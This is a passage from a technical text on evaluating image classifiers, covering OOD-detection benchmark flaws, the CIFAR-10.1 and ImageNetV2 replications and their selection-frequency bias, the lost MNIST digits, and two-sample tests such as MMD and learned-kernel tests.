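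| Dataset and features | Neighbourhood leakage | Inversion rate | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, compressed | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, compressed | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With ten equally large classes and randomly assigned labels, neighbourhood leakage would be about 0.9. CIFAR-10's leakage is close to that, so these features carry little information about what an image shows. This makes an inversion rate of about one half unsurprising. If the classes overlap so much that removing one hardly changes the detector, their AUROCs must average about 0.5, as they do for leaked training classes.

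Reversing the score would not help, because it would improve the result for the inverted classes but worsen it for the others, and a user cannot know in advance which kind of unknown image will appear. A researcher who chooses the direction separately for each class is using the test labels to do so.

Neighbourhood leakage separates Fashion-MNIST from CIFAR-10 well, but it is less reliable within each dataset. The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage, yet the inversion rate rises from 0.03 to 0.23. Ascárate and colleagues tested only one other dataset, Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It resembled CIFAR-10, with leakage of about 0.8 and inversion rates of 0.43 and 0.50. Three datasets are too few to set a cut-off for acceptable leakage.

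The finding also applies only to the features tested. Ahmed and Courville also proposed holding out a CIFAR-10 class, but their classifier learns from the labels of the other nine, which can give much better features than raw pixels. If better features do not remove the overlap, Ascárate and colleagues recommend reporting leakage and direction instability with the AUROC, and treating the benchmark as a stress test of overlapping classes.

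### Why each check misses the other fault

Balachandran ran a version of the neighbourhood check on the 52 validation cases. It distinguished leaked from clean cases with an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the fingerprint reached 0.995. Average neighbourhood leakage was 0.087 in the leaked cases and 0.094 in the clean ones. A class the network has trained on usually forms its own cluster, so its images are mostly neighbours of each other.

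The comparison also put the neighbourhood check at a disadvantage. Its formula uses only the test images and their labels, not the detector's reference data. Twenty of the clean cases were copies of the leaked ones with only the reference data changed, so the check should give the same value to both members of each pair.

The fingerprint misses overlap for the opposite reason. When a held-out class is thoroughly mixed with the normal ones, even a linear classifier trained with labels can't separate them almost perfectly, so its AUROC stays below 0.95 and the fingerprint doesn't flag the class. For example, with last-layer features, the better detector scored only 0.57 on the posts about Mac hardware, but the supervised classifier reached 0.91, so the class wasn't flagged. That was correct for leakage, but it gave no warning that the class was too hard for the detectors. Partial overlap can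 instead cause a false alarm, as it did with the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

The fingerprint does not detect known objects in the OOD set either. Two of the 24 standard pairs used STL-10 as the OOD set for a network trained on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. The supervised classifier separated the datasets perfectly in both cases, probably because the images differ in source and original resolution. The better detector scored 0.80 with the ResNet-50 and 0.77 with the Vision Transformer, both above the 0.65 cut-off. The fingerprint therefore passed a benchmark in which most of the "unknown" images show known classes. Comparing the two class lists would have revealed the overlap.

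## Collecting a matching test set and comparing accuracy

CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 held-out images, so anyone who needs more in-distribution data has to find another dataset and check that it matches. Ideally, that dataset would be a random part of the original collection that its creators had kept hidden. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had no such set for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), so they took the most direct alternative and repeated the original collection process.

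The most common check on a candidate dataset is to run trained classifiers on it. If it comes from the reference distribution, a classifier should be about as accurate on it as on the original test set. For a classifier with true accuracy $a$ and test sets of $m$ and $n$ images, the difference between the two measured accuracies has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{a(1-a)\Big(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\Big)}.$$

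With an accuracy of 93% on 10,000 old images and 2,000 new ones, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points. A gap of more than about 1.2 points, or two standard errors, would be hard to attribute to chance.

### CIFAR-10.1

The new test set is known as CIFAR-10.1. Like CIFAR-10, it comes from Tiny Images, which files each of its 80 million pictures under the keyword that someone entered into a search engine to find it. Recht and colleagues built the set in five steps:

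1. They found the exact copy of every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images and noted its keyword.
2. They kept the 25 most common keywords for each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. The most common one for "airplane" is "stealth bomber", so a search for ordinary airplanes would have produced a different mix.
3. One researcher played the part of the original student labellers. For each keyword, this person looked through the existing CIFAR-10 images and then picked new ones under the original instructions, about 9,000 in all. A second researcher removed any that were unclear or broke the rules.
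4. They sampled from the remaining images so that each keyword had the same share as in CIFAR-10.
5. They removed near-duplicates, both within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10, and drew replacements. This meant inspecting the ten nearest neighbours of every new image.

They stopped at about 2,000 images because some keywords had few good pictures left, and using them up might have made the set harder. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

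The classes were not perfectly balanced. The rare keywords the researchers left out were mostly for ships, so ships made up 8% of the new set instead of 10%. They later made a version with exactly 200 images per class, which slightly raised the accuracy of the weaker models and did not change the best model's accuracy.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, report results for 34 models, including these:

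| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop in points | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 30 → 30 |
| Random features, smallest version | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |

Every model lost accuracy, and even the smallest drop was well beyond sampling error. But the ranking hardly changed, and no model moved by more than four places.

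### Explanations for the drop

Let $A$ stand for accuracy, $S$ for the original test set and $S'$ for the new one. If $S$ comes from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and $S'$ from $\mathcal{D}'$, the drop has three parts:

$$A_S-A_{S'}=(A_S-A_{\mathcal{D}})+(A_{\mathcal{D}}-A_{\mathcal{D}'})+(A_{\mathcal{D}'}-A_{S'}).$$

The first part is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had spent almost ten years choosing models by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 test images, so those scores might have become too high. The second part is the distribution gap, a real difference between the old and new images. The third is sampling error in the new set, which is too small to matter here.

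Across the 34 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is approximately $1.69$ times the CIFAR-10 accuracy minus $72.7$ points, so each point gained on CIFAR-10 went with about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1. If adaptivity were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, recent models should have gained less on CIFAR-10.1 than on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptivity is an unlikely explanation, though they note that it could still have lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount.

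They tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10:

- **Settings tuned to the old test set:** Retuning a VGG network raised its accuracy on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- **A lucky original split:** They reshuffled the original training and test images five times and retrained. Another VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out parts, compared with 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1.
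- **Unfamiliar images:** Adding half of the new set to the training data gave 85.1% and 85.4% on the other half in two trials, compared with 84.9% without it. This is a weak test, because it added only about 1,000 images to 50,000.
- **Images that are hard for people too:** Nine graduate students labelled the hardest 5% of each test set, as judged by how many models failed on them. On average, they did 0.8 points better on the new images.

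A network trained to tell the two test sets apart also did little better than chance. The distribution gap remained the leading hypothesis, mainly by elimination. Recht and colleagues suspect the gap comes from small differences in how people chose the images.

### Near-duplicates in CIFAR's test sets

Some of the original test images are almost copies of training images, which makes the original score too high. A network can classify such an image by remembering its twin. Recht and colleagues found about 800 near-duplicates among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of them right. For a model with 93% accuracy overall, the accuracy $t$ on the other 92% of images follows from

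$$0.93=0.92\,t+0.08\times 1,$$

which gives $t\approx 0.924$. Near-duplicates therefore explain about 0.6 points of a drop of about eight.

The count depends on what qualifies as a duplicate. Recht and colleagues included any pair with the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom or colours differed. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) found fewer duplicates in CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the dataset, used its features to find the closest training image for each test image, and inspected the pairs by hand, starting with the most similar. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100 the numbers were 891 and 104, or about 10%.

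ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100 replace the CIFAR test images that nearly duplicate training images with new ones from Tiny Images. With these test sets, the average error rate of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 for CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same for CIFAR-100, and only two networks swapped places for CIFAR-10.

Those increases probably overstate the effect of the duplicates, because the replacement images seem to be unusually hard. A ResNet-110 made about 526 errors on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 577 on ciFAIR-10, which replaces about 325 of the images. It made no errors on the images with training duplicates, so it must have misclassified roughly 16% of their replacements, compared with 5% to 6% of the images that stayed. The ResNet-110 in the table above had a similar error rate on CIFAR-10.1, at 14.8%. The 16% is uncertain by about four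 points because there are so few replacements, but the two results suggest that two separate teams both picked harder images from Tiny Images than the original labellers had.

### ImageNetV2

The ImageNet experiment shows more clearly how the choice of images affects accuracy. Recht and colleagues reproduced the validation set, which comes almost entirely from Flickr. The training images came from several search engines, so ImageNet's own training and validation sets do not have quite the same distribution.

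They downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, mostly from the year after the ImageNet collection ended. They sorted the search results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have used a model trained on ImageNet and so favoured images that such models recognise.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Each grid also contained some original validation images, so the same workers judged both old and new images.

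From the same candidates, they assembled three test sets with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes:

- **MatchedFrequency** copies the spread of selection frequencies in the original validation set. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bins. If 40% of a class's validation images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images came from that bin.
- **Threshold0.7** samples from images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
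- **TopImages** takes the ten images with the highest selection frequency.

The researchers reviewed every image and replaced wrong labels and near-duplicates. They then compared each version with the original validation set, whose average selection frequency was 0.71:

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
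| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of version shifts accuracy by about 14 points, although all three sets have correct labels and come from the same pool.

"ImageNetV2" usually refers to the MatchedFrequency version, since it was designed to be the closest match to the original. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original to 72.2% on MatchedFrequency, ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 63.3%, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models barely changed, as on CIFAR-10.1.

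### How noisy votes spoil the match

The accuracy drop on MatchedFrequency is puzzling because its selection frequencies look slightly higher than the original test set's. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step.

An image's true selection frequency is the share of all potential annotators who would select it, and ten votes give only a rough estimate. An image with eight votes could be a clear picture or a doubtful one that got more votes than expected by chance. The second is more likely for an image from the new Flickr pool than for one from ImageNet, because ImageNet's creators had already filtered out many doubtful images.

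Suppose, with invented numbers, that clear images have a true frequency of 0.9 and doubtful ones 0.6. The original dataset is 80% clear, and the new pool is only 20% clear. The probability that exactly eight of ten annotators select an image with true frequency $s$ is

$$P(8\mid s)=45\,s^{8}(1-s)^{2},$$

which is 0.194 for a clear image and 0.121 for a doubtful one. Weighting these by the share of each kind gives:

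| | Original dataset | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images overall | 80% | 20% |
| Clear images among those with eight votes | 86.5% | 28.6% |
| Average true frequency among those with eight votes | 0.86 | 0.69 |

A researcher who replaces an original image that got eight votes with a new image that got eight votes will usually get a worse one. If the researcher matches the whole set this way, so that both sets have identical vote counts, only 54% of the new images are clear, compared with 80% of the originals. The average true frequency is 0.76 in the new set and 0.84 in the original. If a classifier correctly labels 85% of clear images and 45% of doubtful ones, its accuracy would drop from 77% on the original set to about 67% on the new one.

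Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a similar case. They assume that true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The ImageNet frequencies follow one with parameters $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. If $p_{\text{flickr}}$ and $p_{\text{orig}}$ are the two distributions, matching on $n$ votes per image produces the mixture

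$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{orig}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{flickr}}(s).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten annotators, 29% of the result still follows the unfiltered pool. This falls to 9% with 40 annotators and approaches zero as the number of annotators grows.

#### Why the original votes hide the problem

The researchers cannot detect the bias from the votes they used for matching, because they chose the new images to have those vote counts. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If someone flips a large pile of fair coins ten times each, about one in 1,024 will land heads every time. Those coins have the same record as two-headed coins, and only more flips would distinguish them. In the example above, ten new annotators per image would select the original images about 84% of the time and the new ones about 76% of the time.

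Engstrom and colleagues collected such new votes, using 40 annotators per image and mixing old and new images in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, compared with 71% and 73% in the earlier votes. ImageNetV2 therefore went from two points above the original images to 4.5 points below them. Both averages rose, probably because the new study paid workers more and required a good record on earlier tasks.

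That change of procedure could raise doubts about the comparison, but a check using only the original votes supports the same conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per candidate image and kept the rest for checking. The five votes overestimated the selected images' average frequency by two to three points. Using fewer votes also made the match worse, as the theory predicts, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 points with ten annotators to 14 points with five.

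#### How much of the drop remained

To estimate the effect on accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to have the same selection frequencies as the original set. When they used the 40 new votes directly, the average gap fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. This estimate still had some bias because 40 votes are noisy too. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Modeling the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

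The last figure depends on the chosen model, but selection frequency accounts for at least half of the drop in all three estimates. The rest could come from other differences between the images, from adaptivity, or from noise that the model leaves out, such as some annotators selecting more images than others regardless of class.

The correction explains the drop in accuracy, but ImageNetV2 is still not a sample from the reference distribution, because its images are, on average, less recognisable to people than the originals. The accuracy gap correctly indicated a shift, even though the votes seemed to rule one out.

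### CIFAR-10.2

In *CIFAR 10.2*, Lu, Nott and colleagues released a second reproduction of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. They also list each image's keyword and its position in Tiny Images so others can trace it. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the procedure again closely followed the original but used different annotators from CIFAR-10.1. The paper classifies both sets as distribution shifts caused by changes in how people filtered the images.

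*Deephys* (2023) reports that accuracy is about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. The images that most strongly activated individual units in a network showed almost the same features in both datasets, such as dogs and planes. But the misclassified images from CIFAR-10.2 included many more wrong labels and difficult pictures. This evidence comes from inspecting examples, so it does not show how much of the gap each cause explains.

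Wrong labels alone could produce a gap of that size. If 10% of the labels in a candidate dataset were wrong, a classifier that recognises 95% of the objects would score only about 86%, even if the images were a perfect sample from the reference distribution.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST allows a stricter test because researchers could reconstruct a lost part of the original test set instead of collecting a new one. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but published only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed them from NIST's collection of handwritten characters, the source of MNIST.

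"Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits" reconstructed details of MNIST's image processing that were missing from the surviving description. It processed the NIST digits, matched the results to the published MNIST training images, and used the remaining differences to correct the procedure. In the final version, called QMNIST, the largest pixel difference between matched images was typically one step on a scale of 0 to 255. About 0.25% of the training images were shifted by a whole pixel. The matching also linked each MNIST digit to its writer.

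They could then separate errors in the reconstruction from differences between the digits. A LeNet-5 network trained on MNIST had these error rates:

| Test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Published MNIST test set | 0.82% |
| QMNIST reconstruction of the same 10,000 digits | 0.81% |
| QMNIST reconstruction of the 50,000 lost digits | 1.08% |

Training on the reconstructed digits gave almost identical figures, so the reconstruction itself did not cause the higher error on the lost digits. The accuracy loss on the lost digits is about a quarter of a point, which is much smaller than the losses on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, and is about 2.6 standard errors if the digits are independent.

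However, digits by the same person are not independent, and the published test set samples writers unevenly, which we know only from the writer records. About half of its images come from high-school students. The other half is a consecutive run of images by only 48 Census Bureau employees, whose digits are much cleaner. The published 10,000 images are therefore not a simple random sample of the full 60,000. Some of the remaining gap could come from the choice of writers, and some from 25 years of tuning on the same test set.

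Yadav and Bottou also explain why rankings survive when accuracies change. Two classifiers tested on the same images share many of their errors, so only the images on which they disagree matter for the comparison. Let $n_{12}$ be the number that only classifier 1 gets wrong and $n_{21}$ the number that only classifier 2 gets wrong. Classifier 1 is worse, with 95% confidence, if

$$n_{12}-n_{21}\ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}.$$

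Suppose that the classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on 10,000 images, with $n_{12}=40$ and $n_{21}=10$. The left side is 30 and the right side is about 12. This gap is large enough that the comparison would remain valid even if it were one of about 4,500. By contrast, after only 50 experiments on the same test set, the first classifier's 2% error rate is uncertain by half a percentage point either way, so it can't be distinguished from 1.7%.

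### Accuracy as a check on the match

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two datasets match, because accuracy only records whether each image was classified correctly. A classifier that recognises 95% of the images in every class would also score 95% on a set containing only ships. Differences that raise accuracy can also cancel out differences that lower it. A mixture of 40% Threshold0.7 and 60% TopImages would have almost the same average accuracy as the original ImageNet validation set, although neither part matches the validation set's selection frequencies. A stricter test is to train a model on each dataset and test it on the other, as researchers have done with the synthetic CIFAR-5M, but this still detects only differences that affect the classifier.

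A clear gap in accuracy is stronger evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show what the difference is. The candidate images may be harder, their labels may be wrong, or the original score may be too high because of near-duplicates or repeated tuning. Only the first is a shift in the images. Before attributing the gap to the images, a researcher can check a sample of labels, remove near-duplicates from both test sets, and include models that nobody tuned on the original test set.

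Testing many models instead of one gives more information about why accuracy changed. If two test sets came from the same distribution, and the original scores were not inflated, the models would scatter around the line where old and new accuracy are equal. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, they lie close to a different straight line. In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the distributions are not identical. The line also makes unusual models easy to notice. For example, a model that had merely memorised the old test set would fall far below it.

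A simple model from the 2019 paper shows how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each classifier $j$ has a skill $s_j$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and a classifier gets an image of difficulty $\tau$ right with probability $\Phi(s_j-\tau)$, its accuracy is

$$A_j=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

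If we apply the inverse normal CDF, $\Phi^{-1}$, to each classifier's accuracies on two test sets and plot the results against each other, the points fall on a straight line. If the sets differ only in average difficulty, every classifier's transformed accuracy changes by the same amount from one set to the other.

On the transformed scale, the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is similar for strong and weak models. The best model's drop from 98.4% to 95.5% is a shift of 0.45, a VGG network's drop from 93.0% to 84.9% is 0.44, and the weakest model's drop from 83.3% to 67.9% is 0.50. Losses of 2.9, 8.1 and 15.4 points may therefore reflect nearly the same increase in difficulty. The slope of 1.69 on the ordinary scale is then mostly a result of accuracy having a ceiling at 100%, and is weak evidence of whether newer models handle new images better.

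The slope also depends on how the test set was made. For ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues found a slope of 1.13 before correcting for selection frequency and 1.01 afterwards, with an uncertainty of 0.09. After the correction, models no longer appear to gain more on the new images than on the old ones, but there is still no sign that progress on the old images failed to carry over.

A straight-line relationship between models' accuracies on the original and new test sets does not show that the new set is in-distribution, since CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 both produce one while differing from the originals. It does show that a mismatched test set can still be useful for comparing classifiers, and CIFAR-10.1 can often be used this way with little risk. But adding CIFAR-10.1 to the ID side of a detection benchmark adds images that the classifier gets wrong more often, and a detector based on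 the classifier's confidence may rank them lower for that reason.

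## Testing whether two samples share a distribution

A two-sample test compares the images instead of a classifier's accuracy on them. It starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that both sets come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is no higher than a significance level fixed in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the distributions differ. At the 5% level, the tester rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. The test's power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions do differ.

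For images, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a representation, which turns each image into a list of numbers. It can be the pixels or the features from a neural network.
2. Choose a statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the two sets are.
3. Find out how the statistic varies under the null hypothesis, by shuffling images between the sets.
4. Compare the observed value with the shuffled values to get the p-value.

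### Getting a p-value by shuffling

A permutation test works for any statistic. Under the null hypothesis, it makes no difference which set an image came from, so the tester can pool all the images, split them at random into two new sets of the original sizes, and recompute the statistic. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance produces.

Suppose each image has one feature. Four reference images have the values 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four candidate images have 4, 6, 7 and 8. The means differ by 3.5. There are 70 ways to divide the eight images into a first and a second set of four, and four of these divisions give a difference of at least 3.5 in either direction. The p-value is 4/70, or 0.057, so a test at the 5% level narrowly fails to reject the hypothesis that the two samples share a distribution.

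With thousands of images nobody can try every division, so testers use a random selection of $B$ shuffles. If $T$ is the observed statistic and $T_b$ its value after shuffle $b$, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b : T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) explain in *CADet* that the formula adds 1 to both counts because the observed division is itself one of $B+1$ equally likely divisions under the null hypothesis. Without the correction, a test with 19 shuffles would have a 1-in-20 chance of returning a p-value of zero, even when both samples come from the same distribution. With 500 shuffles the correction hardly matters, but the p-value still cannot fall below 1/501.

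Shuffling can be slow because each shuffle requires recomputing the statistic. Some statistics have a known distribution under the null hypothesis, which makes shuffling unnecessary. *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (2025) compares the two approaches on CIFAR-10 images, using the same statistic for both. The version without shuffling ran about 1,000 times faster than the one with 1,000 shuffles, with no evidence of lower power.

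### Which representations detect which shifts

A test run on a representation of the data cannot detect a difference that exists only in the information the representation discards. For example, if a candidate dataset contained only one breed of cat, but a classifier gave those cats the same class probabilities as any others, a test on the probabilities would miss the difference. Testing every pixel avoids discarding information, but chance variation in thousands of irrelevant values can hide a real difference in a few.

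In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured this trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the test sets by adding noise, by rotating, moving and zooming images, by making small adversarial changes designed to cause classification errors, and by removing images of one class. They applied most alterations at several strengths and to 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They then counted how often each method detected the shift at the 5% significance level.

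For representations with several features, they used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel test that considers all features together. They also ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With $K$ features, they rejected the null hypothesis only if the smallest p-value from these separate tests was below $0.05/K$. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

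The table gives average detection rates over all the simulated shifts, by the number of images from the altered set:

| Representation | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 | Separate tests, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% | 55% |
| Principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% | 55% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% | 59% |
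| Class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% | 50% |
| Predicted class only | 22% | 46% | 57% | – |
| Classifier of old against new images | 21% | 51% | 67% | – |

The principal components are the 32 weighted combinations of pixels that vary most. The untrained autoencoder is a network with random weights that compresses an image into 32 numbers. The predicted class and the output of the classifier that distinguishes old images from new ones are each one number per image, so each needed only one test. The first three columns show those results.

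The class probabilities of an ordinary classifier did best with separate tests, and such a classifier is often already available. Using only the predicted class lost much of the information. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly with 100 images but improved as the sample grew. Since the averages include shifts that are almost too weak to detect, they are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting the power of a particular test.

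The kind of shift mattered at least as much as the representation:

| Shift | Class probabilities, 1,000 images | Class probabilities, 10,000 | Untrained autoencoder with MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Strong noise | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Small rotations, movements and zooms | 70% | 93% | 63% |
| Large rotations, movements and zooms | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Adversarial changes | 83% | 90% | 40% |
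| Missing images of one class | 40% | 70% | 30% |

In the last row, even with 10,000 images, the best method missed 30% of the cases in which some or all images of one class were absent, so a candidate dataset can pass the test despite such a gap. *PTED* (2026) also reports that a dropped class is harder to detect in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, plausibly because the CIFAR-10 classes are less clearly separated.

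If the candidate images have labels, counting the images in each class is a much better check. Suppose one of ten equal classes has lost half its images. Its share falls from 10% to about 5.3%, a difference of four standard errors with 1,000 images in each set.

Class probabilities can also miss changes in image quality. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses activations from inside the classifier. It measures the distance from each image's activations to the average for each class, then runs a separate test on each distance. In one experiment, half of the MNIST images in one set were blurred, and the sets were compared using samples of 100. At the strongest blur, the method detected the shift 92% of the time, compared with 5% for class probabilities. For moderately strong noise, the rates were 93% and 18%. The method did not improve detection when only the class proportions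 changed.

No representation was best for every shift. A tester can use classifier outputs and label counts to check class content, but should use features from earlier layers or pixels to check image quality. As with AUROC, the classifier should not have been trained on the reference images, or the test could find a difference even when both samples come from the same distribution.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

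MMD compares similarities within the two sets with similarities between them. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two images are. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent images from distribution $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent images from distribution $Q$, then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(X,X')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

When the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD is usually positive when reference images resemble each other more than they resemble candidate images. Testers estimate each average from the available pairs of images, without comparing any image with itself.

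A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $h$ is the kernel width. Two identical images have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows beyond $h$. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions of the chosen features are identical. FID has no such guarantee.

The guarantee applies to the distributions, but a finite sample may be far too small to reveal the difference between them. In the earlier example where FID fails, a feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one dataset and follows a standard normal distribution in the other. With a kernel width of 1, the squared MMD is about 0.044. The difference is easy to detect with samples of 1,000, because the estimate between two normal samples of that size varies by chance by about 0.0008. With a width of 10, the squared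 MMD falls to about 0.000000007, far below the chance variation of about 0.00003. Such a wide kernel assigns nearly the same similarity to every pair of values, so the test in effect compares only the means, which are equal.

A width that is too small also makes nearly every similarity close to zero, because no two photographs are exactly alike. The estimate then depends on only the few pairs that happen to be close together. A common rule sets the width in proportion to the median distance between images in the pooled sample. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (Santoro and Panaretos, 2025) uses this rule to choose a range of widths from 0.02 to 10 times the median.

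A well-chosen kernel width does not make up for a poor measure of distance. Measured in pixels, a photograph of a cat may be closer to a photograph of a dog on a similar background than to one of another cat. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) note in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* that a Gaussian kernel on pixels detects pixel-level shifts in MNIST reasonably well. It would need huge samples to detect shifts in meaning in more complex photographs.

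Wei and colleagues also address unequal sample sizes, since candidate datasets are often much larger or smaller than the reference set. Earlier methods for fitting a kernel assumed equal sizes, so testers had to leave out part of the larger set while fitting. Wei and colleagues' method can use all the images. However, the size of the smaller set limits how much the chance variation in MMD shrinks, so adding candidate images cannot make up for a small reference sample.

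### Fitting the kernel on separate data

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, let a neural network learn which differences matter. Their method, MMD-D, uses the kernel

$$k_\omega(x,y)=\big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi_\omega(x),\phi_\omega(y))+\epsilon\big]\,q(x,y).$$

The network $\phi_\omega$ turns images into features, $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. The small positive number $\epsilon$ lets the test detect any difference, given large enough samples, even if the network has learned poor features.

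Training maximises the ratio of the squared MMD to the standard deviation of its estimate, because this ratio largely determines power. If $n$ is the number of images in each set, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is the standard deviation of the estimate when the distributions differ, and $r$ is the rejection threshold for $n$ times the estimate, then

$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\text{MMD}^2}{\sigma}-\frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right),$$

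where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As $n$ grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks. Maximising the MMD alone would not work as well, because a kernel can increase the measured difference and the noise together.

The network must not train on the images used for the final test. Given enough capacity, it can learn features that separate any two finite sets of images, including two random samples of CIFAR-10. The observed MMD would then be large because the kernel fits that particular division, while shuffled divisions would give much smaller values. As a result, the test would almost always reject the hypothesis that the two samples share a distribution, even when they do.

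Liu and colleagues therefore split both sets. They fit the kernel on one part, freeze it, and use the other part to compute the MMD for the observed division and for every shuffle. Under the null hypothesis, the frozen kernel is no more likely to give a large MMD for the observed division of the new images than for a shuffled one. The tester could avoid the split by refitting the kernel for every shuffle, but 500 shuffles would require training 500 more networks.

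Splitting the data leaves fewer images for the test, so the learned kernel has to be good enough to compensate. It was good enough in an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who tested 400 real MNIST digits against 400 from an image generator. Their learned-kernel test, MMD-D, detected the difference 99.6% of the time, compared with 36.3% for a Gaussian kernel with a fitted width.

Recent tests with other kinds of network keep the same split. In *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) pair each reference image with a candidate image and blend them. If the distributions are equal, an even blend contains no clue about which image came from the reference set. They train a network to find such clues on one part of the data and measure its success on the other.

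### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test labels the reference images 0 and the candidate images 1, trains a classifier on part of each set, and measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of images from both sets, the expected accuracy is 50% under the null hypothesis that the sets share a distribution, however good the classifier is.

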